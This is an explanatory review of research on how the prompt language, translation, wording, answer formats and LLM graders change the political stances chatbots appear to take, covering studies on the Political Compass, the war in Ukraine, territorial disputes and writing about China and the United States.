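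Official Chinese positions can also appear in answers about other countries. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked chatbots about politically sensitive topics outside China, such as human rights and ethnic minorities. Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Significant insertions of this kind appeared in 24% of English answers, and changing the language more than doubled that share.

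Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared how prompt language and a model's country of origin affect the stances it takes. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, using 36,000 prompts in matched English and Chinese versions. They measured differences in stance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers contain each stance in the same proportions and rises as the proportions differ. The divergence averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. Language had the larger effect on many issues about China, and country of origin had the larger effect on most issues about the United States.

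Their refusal rates on issues about China show the two causes working together:

| Model | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 1.7% | 5.3% |

The Chinese models refused about as rarely as the American ones in English. They refused several times as often in Chinese, while the American models' refusal rates hardly changed. The rates are far below Pan and Xu's, probably because few of these writing tasks touched subjects that the government suppresses completely.

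Uneven post-training could produce this pattern, which neither origin nor language produces alone. If a Chinese developer used mainly Chinese examples to teach its model to refuse, the refusals would carry over only partly to English, much as Llama's refusals of harmful requests carried over only partly to Somali. American developers don't have to follow China's rules, so there must be another reason their models answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese. A likely one is state media in the training text.

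## Separating a language effect from translation, wording and chance

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot the same question about Crimea in English and then in Ukrainian, and the answers differ. At least five things other than the language could cause the difference, and each needs its own check.

| Other possible cause | How it could affect a test about Crimea | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model gives different answers to the same English question | Ask several times in each language |
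| Translation | The English prompt uses "annexed" and the Russian one uses "rejoined" | Repeat the test with an independent translation |
| Wording | "Is Crimea Russian?" and "Does Crimea belong to Russia?" get different answers | Paraphrase the question within each language |
| Answer scale | The model leans towards "no" in English but not in Ukrainian | Use a second questionnaire or another answer format |
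| Grader | An LLM grader gives Ukrainian answers higher marks than equivalent English ones | Compare the grader with native speakers of each language |

A translation can change the question as well as the language, and this is easy to overlook. It happened with the Michigan voter question and with Pan and Xu's "50 Cent Party" prompt.

### Chance and wording

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a question at that setting reveals little about how much the answers would vary in normal use.

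Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured chance and wording separately. They gave twelve models ten questions from international surveys, on subjects such as religion, abortion and national pride. They asked each question ten times with identical instructions, and then with 30 versions of the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and question they calculated

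noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over rewordings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences the survey is supposed to detect. That happened in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%. A change of tone alone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, moved by only 0.1.

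Adding the two spreads probably overstates the combined noise, since they would partly cancel out if they were independent. But the study understates chance variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran on settings that gave the same answer every time. Nguyen and Ahmad compared models, but a study of languages could use the same calculation with the spread between languages as the denominator.

Rewording the question can matter more than rewording the instructions. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Haller and colleagues in which some paraphrases of a political statement turned a model's agreement into disagreement. If a model does that within English, a single disagreement between its English and Ukrainian answers is weak evidence of a language effect. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025)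 cites research that varied language and phrasing together and found that the language effect depended on the question. Only some answers were consistent across languages, and an average over a whole questionnaire can hide this difference.

### Answer scales and measurement invariance

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether language models do the same, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. One version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", and another asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clause was valid. A model that judged only the legal text would give equivalent answers to both.

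In English, all five models gave the answer equivalent to "no" more often when the question was in yes/no form. GPT-4o's share of such answers rose from 37% to 63% in English but fell from 83% to 63% in German. Four of the five models also tended to answer "no" in English when Braun asked whether they disagreed, which contradicted their other answers. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

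Braun's results show that researchers can't assume a model uses "yes" and "no" in the same way everywhere, but they can't show that language caused the contrast, because each language had its own set of legal questions. If "no" were the left-wing answer to most statements in a questionnaire, a habit of saying "no" in English could look like a political leaning. *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Meyer and colleagues on 29 psychological questionnaires, in which this kind of response bias explained 81–90% of the variance in language models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

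Psychologists have a name for what a questionnaire needs before anyone can compare scores between groups. Measurement invariance means that the test measures the same thing in every group or language. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the attitude the test is meant to measure, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. Among people with the same attitude, the distribution of scores should not depend on the group. Suppose an English speaker and a French speaker support free markets equally strongly. If the French phrase for "strongly agree" sounds more extreme than the English one, the French speaker may choose "agree" and get a lower score. The test is then not invariant, because people with the same attitude get different scores.

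Researchers disagree about how strictly to require that a questionnaire measure the same thing in every country. According to *GYROval*, Sokolov found that a widely used index of "emancipative values", which covers subjects such as personal choice, doesn't meet this requirement even when people answer it. Only its questions on reproductive and sexual choice were comparable across countries. Welzel, who created the index, rejects the strict requirement. Some differences between a chatbot's scores in two languages may therefore come from weaknesses the questionnaire already had. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that translated versions of the same item can change models' scores by 5–20%.

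There is also no independent way to measure ξ in a chatbot, and it isn't clear that chatbots have political attitudes at all. Researchers can still test a more practical version of invariance by checking whether their conclusions hold when they change the language, translation, wording or questionnaire.

### The Political Compass in three languages

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran all of these checks on the Political Compass test, a questionnaire that many studies have given to chatbots. The test has 62 statements on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers produce an economic score, from left (negative) to right (positive), and a social score, from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive). The test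 has official versions in many languages, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) collected 14 of them.

The researchers gave the official English, Spanish and French versions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. They ran each version four times per model, at a temperature of 0.5 so that the runs could differ. They sent each statement in a separate request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They obtained 3,711 usable answers out of a planned 3,720.

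Eighteen statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. Each answer carries a number of points. The economic score is the total points from its statements divided by 8, plus a constant. The social score is the total from its statements divided by 19.5, plus another constant.

To compare Spanish with English, the researchers matched the answers statement by statement:

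D = (1/c) × Σ (Sᵢ − Eᵢ)

Sᵢ is the average number of points statement i earned over the four Spanish runs, and Eᵢ is the average over the four English runs. The sum includes only statements with usable answers in both languages, so a missing answer can't create a difference by itself. The divisor c is 8 for the economic score and 19.5 for the social score. The constants cancel out.

Suppose agreeing with one economic statement scores 4 points and disagreeing scores −4. A model agrees in three English runs and disagrees in one, averaging 2. It disagrees in all four Spanish runs, averaging −4. The difference is −6, and dividing by 8 gives −0.75, so this one statement moves the model three quarters of a point to the left in Spanish.

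These are the economic scores:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.651 | −3.526 | −0.870 |
| GPT-4o | −5.683 | −5.745 | −6.620 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.714 | −5.808 | −7.433 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.276 | −6.276 | −5.964 |
| Mistral Large | −4.870 | −6.589 | −6.183 |

All five models are left of centre in every language, so an audit that checked only which side they were on would find no change. But Mistral Large is the least left-wing of the five in English and the most left-wing in Spanish, which reverses four of the ten pairwise rankings. The other four models keep the same order.

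Some reversals are much weaker evidence of a language effect than others. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are within 0.07 points of one another on the economic axis in English, so their order there is close to arbitrary. Mistral Large is 0.78 points from its nearest neighbour in English but only 0.31 points from Qwen-2.5 in Spanish, so its reversal with that model is the least certain. On the social axis, four pairs reverse between English and Spanish. But the four models involved are all within about 0.31 points of one another in Spanish, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large are 0.06 points apart in English. A fifth or sixth run might have put some of them in a different order.

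Mistral Large's economic shift of −1.719 is unlikely to be due to chance, because the shifts calculated separately for each of the four runs had a standard deviation of only 0.24. A larger risk is that a few statements produced the shift. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points per statement, compared with 0.47 for a social statement. Two such economic switches would therefore exceed Mistral Large's entire shift.

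Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested for chance effects by resampling. They drew 18 statements at random from the 18 economic ones, allowing repeats, so some statements counted more than once and others not at all. They then recalculated the shift between languages, and repeated the process 10,000 times. They called a shift robust if at least the middle 90% of the results were on the same side of zero. Of the 30 shifts (five models, two axes and three pairs of languages), 13 were robust. Five were in GPT-3.5, the oldest model, and none were in Qwen-2.5.

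### Changing the translation, the wording and the test

The official Spanish version might not say the same thing as the English one. Before looking at the answers, the researchers checked all 62 statements for changes in meaning and flagged ten. Leaving those ten out didn't change the direction of any robust shift between Spanish and English.

They also made new Spanish and French versions with DeepL, a machine translation service, and repeated the test. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and stayed robust. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift between English and Spanish, which shrank from −1.719 to −1.188 and was no longer robust.

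That shift caused the most striking change in the rankings. It still varied little between runs, so the problem was that it depended on particular statements. With the new translation, Mistral Large was still to the left of GPT-3.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 in Spanish, though it had been to their right in English. It was no longer the most left-wing model in Spanish, because GPT-4o had moved past it. Six other shifts became robust only with the new translations, so a single translation can also hide a difference.

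The researchers made the paraphrases by using DeepL to translate each version into German and back. This changed the wording of 53 English, 57 Spanish and 59 French statements. The table compares the economic shift from English to Spanish under the three sets of wording.

| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Paraphrased in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.125 (robust) | +2.656 (robust) | −0.031 |
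| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −0.625 | −1.906 (robust) |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | +0.250 | −1.031 (robust) |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | +0.594 | −1.469 (robust) |
| Mistral Large | −1.719 (robust) | −1.188 | −1.562 (robust) |

With paraphrased statements, GPT-3.5 no longer shifted to the right between English and Spanish, and three models that had barely moved now shifted clearly to the left. Much of this change probably came from the English paraphrases. They moved the economic scores of four models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, whereas switching from official English to official Spanish moved the five models by an average of 0.8 points, regardless of direction. The researchers collected answers to the paraphrased statements in separate sessions and don't treat the change as purely an effect of wording. Translating a statement into German and back can also alter its meaning. Even so, an economic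 difference of about a point between English and Spanish on this test is hard to distinguish from a difference in wording.

Five of the ten shifts between English and French were robust with the official versions, the new translation and the paraphrases, compared with only two for Spanish. One of the five was GPT-5.2's economic shift to the left, which was −1.719 with the official versions, −1.625 with the new translation and −3.062 with the paraphrases. The two for Spanish were social shifts, in which GPT-4o and Mistral Large became more libertarian.

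The last check used a different questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. Answers again varied with language, but not in the same way. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all shifted robustly to the economic left in Spanish, while GPT-3.5's earlier shift to the right did not recur. Mistral Large moved left in Spanish under both questionnaires and all three sets of wording, which makes the direction of its shift fairly credible, though the size is much less certain. In a further test, the researchers told the models to answer as supporters of particular Argentine political movements, and Mistral Large's shifts did not reappear in the same form.

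Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that an audit measures a combination of model, language and questionnaire, not a political position that exists apart from them. They don't claim to have isolated the effect of language. Their evidence rules out chance and the official translations as explanations for the larger differences. They have weaker evidence against wording as an explanation, and they tested three European languages that all have plenty of training text.

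Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that changing the test had an even larger effect. On Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions, models agreed most with left-wing parties. When Barmettler asked leading models how they would vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, most agreed more with centre and centre-right parties.

The referendums also reduce the translation problem, because the Swiss government publishes its own explanations in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, compared with 58% for Llama 4 Maverick and 50% for a newer version of Mistral Large. Mistral Large answered yes to 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Barmettler ran the models at temperature 0 with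 a fixed random seed, so the study doesn't measure how much answers vary by chance. A few of the mismatches could be close calls that would change on another run, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Mistral Large's.

### Multiple-choice tests and ordinary answers

Levy Yeyati and colleagues required chatbots to reply with a single number from 0 to 3, which few users ask for. In an ordinary conversation, a model can give arguments for both sides, add conditions or decline to choose. A forced choice removes those options, so critics object that it measures something users never see. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that the Political Compass doesn't capture the full range of open-ended answers, but defends it as a consistent way to compare millions of responses. Longer answers would have made an experiment of that size impractical.

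The answer format can change the result as well as simplify it. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, of the models tested, Mistral 7B had the highest bias score on multiple-choice questions (16.4%) and the lowest in free text (1.4%). Some of that drop may come from the LLM that classified the free-text answers, which sometimes labeled them as uncertain too readily. The questions concerned gender, but political questions aren't obviously less prone to the same problem. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) added open-text answers to its multiple-choice test because they are closer to how people normally use chatbots.

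Studies of open-ended answers partly rebut the critics, because they show that language effects aren't just a product of forced choices. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in one model's descriptions differed with the language of the prompt. The differences that Waight and colleagues and Lim and Röttger found also came from open-ended answers.

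But these findings don't confirm any particular shift on the Political Compass. A model could choose a more left-wing option in French than in English and still write the same balanced essay on taxation in both languages. It could also write different essays while choosing the same option. To show that a questionnaire predicts the answers users get, researchers would need to run both kinds of test on the same model, in the same languages and on the same issues.

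### Graders that score languages differently

Large studies of open-ended answers usually rely on an LLM grader. If the grader is stricter in one language, it can create a difference that isn't in the answers.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave graders the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations that people had checked. Average scores on a 1-to-5 scale differed by up to about half a point between languages. Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest-scoring languages, while Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. Reward models scored English lowest of all. Languages with less text online generally got higher scores. The gap was at least as large for two more capable graders, reaching 0.6 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.3 for Qwen3-32B on safety questions.

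The usual test of a grader, which checks whether it prefers the better of two answers in the same language, would miss a bias toward one language. Graders often passed this test more than 90% of the time, because adding half a point to every Hindi answer doesn't change their order. The problem appears when a developer applies a single pass mark to all languages. With the same pass mark, one reward model passed 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. In one case, an answer that accepted a loaded premise about free speech failed in English, but its Ukrainian translation passed.

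These scores measure quality and safety, not political stance, so they don't show which side a grader would favour on Crimea. But they do mean that equally balanced answers could get an average balance score of 4.2 in Ukrainian and 3.9 in English.

Asking a grader to choose between two answers avoids the problem of a shared pass mark, but the grader's choices can still vary with language. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four graders 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. The graders changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of their verdicts when the language changed. All four were most accurate in English, so close calls alone don't explain the changes. However, an LLM translated the answers and may have altered some of them.

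Yin also had the graders compare an English answer with its Chinese translation. They usually called it a tie, but when they didn't, they chose the Chinese version more often. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most graders favoured English answers when the question was in English. Researchers therefore can't correct for grader bias by subtracting a standard amount from one language's scores, because even the direction of the bias depends on the grader and the task.

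Using a larger grader isn't a reliable fix either. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages and measured consistency between languages with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average was about 0.3. Neither a larger model nor multilingual training directly improved it, but combining several graders helped.

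The most direct way to check an LLM grader is to have native speakers mark a sample of the same answers. Many studies skip this check in the languages where it matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM graders on multilingual or less widely supported languages. Eight didn't check the grader against any human or reference answers. Others checked only some languages. One of these used its grader in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

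*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) used the fuller check. Its researchers wanted to label phrases in which a chatbot corrected, praised or agreed with a user's false statement. Two native speakers of each of five languages labelled 200 lines of chatbot answers, and the researchers compared their labels with an LLM's. The figures below use Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters.

| Language | Agreement between the two native speakers | Agreement between native speakers and the LLM |
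|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 |

In English, the LLM grader agreed with the native speakers almost as well as they agreed with each other. In Yoruba, its agreement with the two speakers was 0.22 lower than their agreement with each other, even though they agreed more closely than the speakers of any other language. So the extra errors in Yoruba probably come from the grader rather than the difficulty of the task. A study that checked only the English labels would have missed these errors.

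Translating every answer into English before grading would put them all on one scale, but it can change their tone. Both German speakers rejected some labels based on English translations, because "vivid" counted as praise in English while "bildhaft" did not in German. Waight and colleagues faced the same risk when they translated GPT-3.5's answers. Their questions about other countries were a partial check. A general shift in tone should have appeared there too, but the research assistants showed almost no preference on those questions.

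## How much answers about wars, borders and governments shift

Researchers have found that changing the prompt language sometimes changes how strongly a chatbot favours one side of a dispute, and sometimes changes which side it favours. The result depends on the dispute. It also depends on the question format, because a question that accepts only the name of a country can't show a change in strength.

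Two early studies measured these shifts differently. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* took its territorial disputes from an English Wikipedia article and made models choose between the claimants, so any difference between languages meant the model had switched claimants. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish-Kurdish one. The estimates were 27% lower in the attacker's language, give or take 11 percentage points. If the model put the deaths from an Israeli strike at 100 in Arabic, that would mean about 73 in Hebrew, and at most one of those figures can be right. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but later researchers have also asked about conflicts in the languages of both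 sides.

### One war in 112 languages

In September 2026, Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, extended this idea to languages spoken far from the fighting. For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, arranged in ten pairs. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement blames NATO's expansion for the war and the pro-Ukrainian statement blames Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Other pairs cover sanctions, military aid and the terms of a fair peace. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 ratings.

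Chupilkin summarised the ratings for each language as a balance:

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance runs from −100 to 100, and negative scores favour Ukraine. A model that gave the pro-Russian statements an average of 20 out of 100 and the pro-Ukrainian ones an average of 70 would score −50. Pairing the statements removes a common distortion, because if a model agrees more readily with everything in a certain language, both averages rise and the balance stays the same.

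| Language | Balance, averaged over the three models |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The average answer favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, from Ukrainian, which had the lowest score, to Sango, which had the highest. The Ukrainian and Russian scores differed by 25.5 points. Each language's score averages 600 ratings, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

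On this test, most of the gap between Russian and Ukrainian comes from the Ukrainian answers, which are unusually pro-Ukrainian. Chupilkin used countries' official languages to convert the language scores into scores for 197 countries, and the average country scored −47.92. The Russian score is only 3 points from that average, so answers in Russian are fairly typical by world standards, while the Ukrainian score is more than 22 points away.

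English was one of the 112 languages, but the paper gives no separate score for it. The paper therefore doesn't show how far the English answers were from the Russian or Ukrainian ones, or what an English-only test of these models would have found.

### Scores that resemble world politics

After Ukraine, the countries with the most pro-Ukrainian scores were Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland. The Central African Republic, Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos were towards the other end. Chupilkin compared the country scores with three outside measures. For one of them, he took six UN General Assembly resolutions on the war and counted a vote in favour as 0, an abstention as 0.5 and a vote against as 1.

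| Outside measure | Countries | Correlation with balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.569 |
| Lack of support for the UN resolutions | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.707 |

A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two measures have a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means they have no such relationship. All three correlations are in the direction one would expect from world politics. Answers in the national language are less pro-Ukrainian where people like Russia more or governments give Ukraine less aid. A straight line accounts for about 32% of the variation for public opinion, 15% for UN votes and 50% for aid, calculated by squaring each correlation.

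The pattern doesn't depend on one statement or one model. Removing any single pair of statements barely changed the order of the countries, and each model separately showed the same three relationships. Countries with the same set of languages get identical scores and so appear in the data several times, but the correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin merged them. A shared score can't distinguish between two Spanish-speaking countries whose governments disagree about the war.

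The published margins of error cover less uncertainty than they may seem to. For public opinion, the 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.62 reflects only uncertainty about the statements and ratings, and treats the 35 countries as fixed. A standard calculation that treats the countries as a random sample gives about 0.29 to 0.76. The relationship is still clearly positive, but its strength is much less certain.

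### What else could move the scores

Software both translated the statements and checked the translations, and Chupilkin acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the statements mean the same thing in every language. The Political Compass experiments showed that a new translation can remove a shift or create one. One mistranslated statement can't have produced the whole pattern, because the pattern remains when any single pair is removed. But a harsher or softer style throughout one language's translation could still change that language's score.

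Weak language skills could also look like sympathy for Russia. A model that half understands a statement may give it a rating near the middle of the scale. If that brings all its ratings closer together by a factor of k, the balance shrinks by the same factor:

new balance = k × old balance, with k between 0 and 1

Because all the scores are negative, moving them closer to zero makes them look more Russia-leaning. Sango is an obvious candidate for this effect because it has very little text online. The Central African Republic, whose official languages are Sango and French, scored −38.25. If that score is the average of the two languages, French must have scored about −49, which is slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country. In that case, Sango alone puts the country at the Russia-leaning end of the list. Chupilkin points out that Russia has military ties with the Central African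 Republic, Mali and Algeria and calls the overlap suggestive, but a poor grasp of Sango would explain the Central African Republic's score just as well.

This explanation works much less well for Russian. It would require ratings in Russian to have only 64% of their spread in Ukrainian, even though models have a great deal of Russian text to learn from. It also can't easily explain the 11-point gap between Swedish and Mandarin. For smaller languages, a control subject would help show whether the explanation holds. Waight and colleagues used one when they asked about the United States in all 37 of their languages.

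Chupilkin suggests that wartime messaging in many languages ends up in training text. Waight and colleagues' findings on Chinese state media make that plausible, but Chupilkin did not trace any of the messages through training data. The models he tested also gave numerical ratings, so we can't tell from a 25-point gap what a person would notice in two ordinary answers.

### Twenty-four issues and four ways to change a prompt

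In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) recorded which side a model took instead of how strongly it agreed. They asked nine models about 24 issues, including Crimea, Kashmir, Tibet and the Aegean islands that Greece and Turkey dispute. For each issue, they asked three versions of a direct question in English and treated the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they altered the prompt in one of four ways and counted how often the stance changed.

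The researchers tested other languages on only 18 issues, because subjects such as women's rights have no local language, and on only seven models, because two small ones couldn't answer the translated questions. The paper's totals include all nine models for the other three methods, which makes the effect of language look weaker than it was. The table therefore counts only the seven models that received every kind of prompt.

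| Change to the prompt | Stances that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a language of the countries involved | 30 of 126 | 24% |
| Adding an argument against the model's stance | 27 of 168 | 16% |
| Adding an argument for each side | 25 of 168 | 15% |
| Reversing the wording of the question | 15 of 168 | 9% |

Switching the language of the question changed more stances than any other method, even with fewer opportunities to do so. The comparison slightly favours language, though, because when a dispute involved two languages, Alali and colleagues counted a change if the answer in either one differed from the English answer.

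DeepSeek changed stance with the language of the question on seven issues, GPT-4o and o3-mini on six each, GPT-4o-mini on four, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three each, and Grok-3-mini on one.

Seven issues were disputes between countries with different languages. In 18 of the 49 combinations of model and issue (36.7%), the model took opposite stances in the two languages. GPT-4o-mini, for example, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

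Of the 216 stances recorded (nine models on 24 issues), 118 stayed the same under every method tried. No model changed its answer that Palestinians are oppressed, or that the blockade of Qatar by four Arab states in 2017 was unjustified. The seven models sided with Ukraine on the war that began in 2022, however the researchers changed the prompt. Only DeepSeek changed sides on Crimea, and only under one of the four methods.

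Some of the reversals are weak evidence of a language effect. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models gave at least one opposite answer when the researchers reworded the English question, so a reversal between two other languages could easily come from differences in wording. The Aegean result is more convincing, because rewording the English question reversed answers from only two of the nine models. The researchers ran each wording only once, at a temperature of 0.9, so some reversals may be due to chance.

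Translation is a problem here too. In English and Ukrainian, one question about the war asks which side is justified, but the printed Russian version asks, roughly, which side "came out" in the conflict. The models still chose Ukraine overall, so this error didn't create a reversal, but similar errors may have affected other questions.

### What models write about China and the United States

Lim and Röttger had models write letters, reports and stories in English and Chinese, then classified each text as supportive, neutral or critical of the issue in the prompt. A model's net lean is its percentage of supportive texts minus its percentage of critical ones.

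| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On issues about China, three of the four models went from critical to supportive, on average, when the prompt was in Chinese. Llama remained critical, but much less so. Neutral texts were still the most common kind for every model in both languages, making up between 43% and 67%, so a user who asked for one letter or report about China would most likely have got a neutral text in either language.

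The effect of language varies widely between issues. When asked to write about Xi Jinping's approach to governance, GPT-4o-mini produced mostly neutral texts in English, but supportive texts were the most common in Chinese. Language also had a large effect on texts about China's handling of COVID-19 and its push for technological self-reliance.

Lim and Röttger conclude that prompts in English produce more positive writing about US issues. Their figures support that for the two Chinese models, but the two American models wrote more positively about US issues in Chinese. Switching to Chinese therefore strengthened whatever lean each model already had. "Supportive" also refers to the issue, not the country, so a supportive text about one item on the US list, Chinese-Russian cooperation against the United States, doesn't favour Washington.

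Grader bias probably doesn't explain these shifts. The LLM grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched trained human annotators about equally well in both languages, scoring 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, where 1 is perfect. Each model answered each prompt only once, at temperature 0, so the data don't show how much answers vary when a prompt is repeated in the same language, but the shifts are measured across thousands of prompts in each language.

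### How models rate political leaders

A model can become more favourable to authoritarian leaders only because it becomes more favourable to all leaders. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) provide the figures needed to check this. They asked eight models the same 39 questions about the leaders of 197 countries, in English and Mandarin. They adapted the questions from opinion surveys, asking, for example, whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy, and converted the answers to a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable).

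| Average over the eight models | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian leaders | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Democratic leaders | +0.11 | +0.21 |
| Gap between them | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Authoritarian leaders scored 0.17 points higher in Mandarin, and democratic leaders scored 0.10 higher, so well over half of the authoritarian leaders' gain was an increase that both groups shared. The remaining 0.07 points narrowed the gap between the groups by about a third. The gap narrowed in six models and widened slightly in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta.

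Five of the eight models switched from a negative to a positive average rating of authoritarian leaders when the language changed, although GPT-4o's change was tiny. But all eight rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones in both languages. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta are less reliable because those models often refused to answer.

The researchers also used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes by how much respondents agree with 30 statements, including one about punishing insults to honour. Every model scored higher in Mandarin, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. Agreeing with any statement raises the score, so models could also score higher if they were simply more inclined to agree in Mandarin. Chupilkin avoids this problem by using pairs of opposed statements.

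For a more open question, the researchers asked the models who would be a role model for each of 222 nationalities. The models named political figures in 38% of cases in English and 45% in Mandarin. An LLM grader classified 36% of those named in English and 42% of those named in Mandarin as authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. Multiplying these percentages puts authoritarian figures at about 14% of all role models in English and 19% in Mandarin, so a user asking in English would also have met such names fairly often.

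### One document described in Russian and Ukrainian

*The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) closely compares ChatGPT 5.2's analyses of one political document in two conversations, one prompted in Russian and the other in Ukrainian. The document is a statement that Ukrainian civil society groups published in May 2019, listing "red lines" that the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, should not cross, such as holding separate negotiations with Russia or delaying integration with NATO. In both conversations, Smirnov supplied the English text and asked ChatGPT to translate it, explain its political meaning and describe the people who signed it.

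The two analyses agreed on the facts. Both gave the correct date, noted that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote, and observed that the signatories included no mass organisations such as trade unions. They judged those facts very differently:

| Subject | Answer in Russian | Answer in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| The document | a "manifesto of limited sovereignty" | a "political declaration of conditions of loyalty" |
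| The signatories | a "quasi-elite" | a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" |
| Their role | "ideological supervision" | "normative restraint from below" |

The Russian answer also stated that the document was not a defence of democracy, while the Ukrainian answer called it a classic example of restraining those in power. Smirnov links the Russian answer to the way Russian state media describe Western-funded Ukrainian organisations, and the Ukrainian answer to Western political science, and treats neither as a neutral standard.

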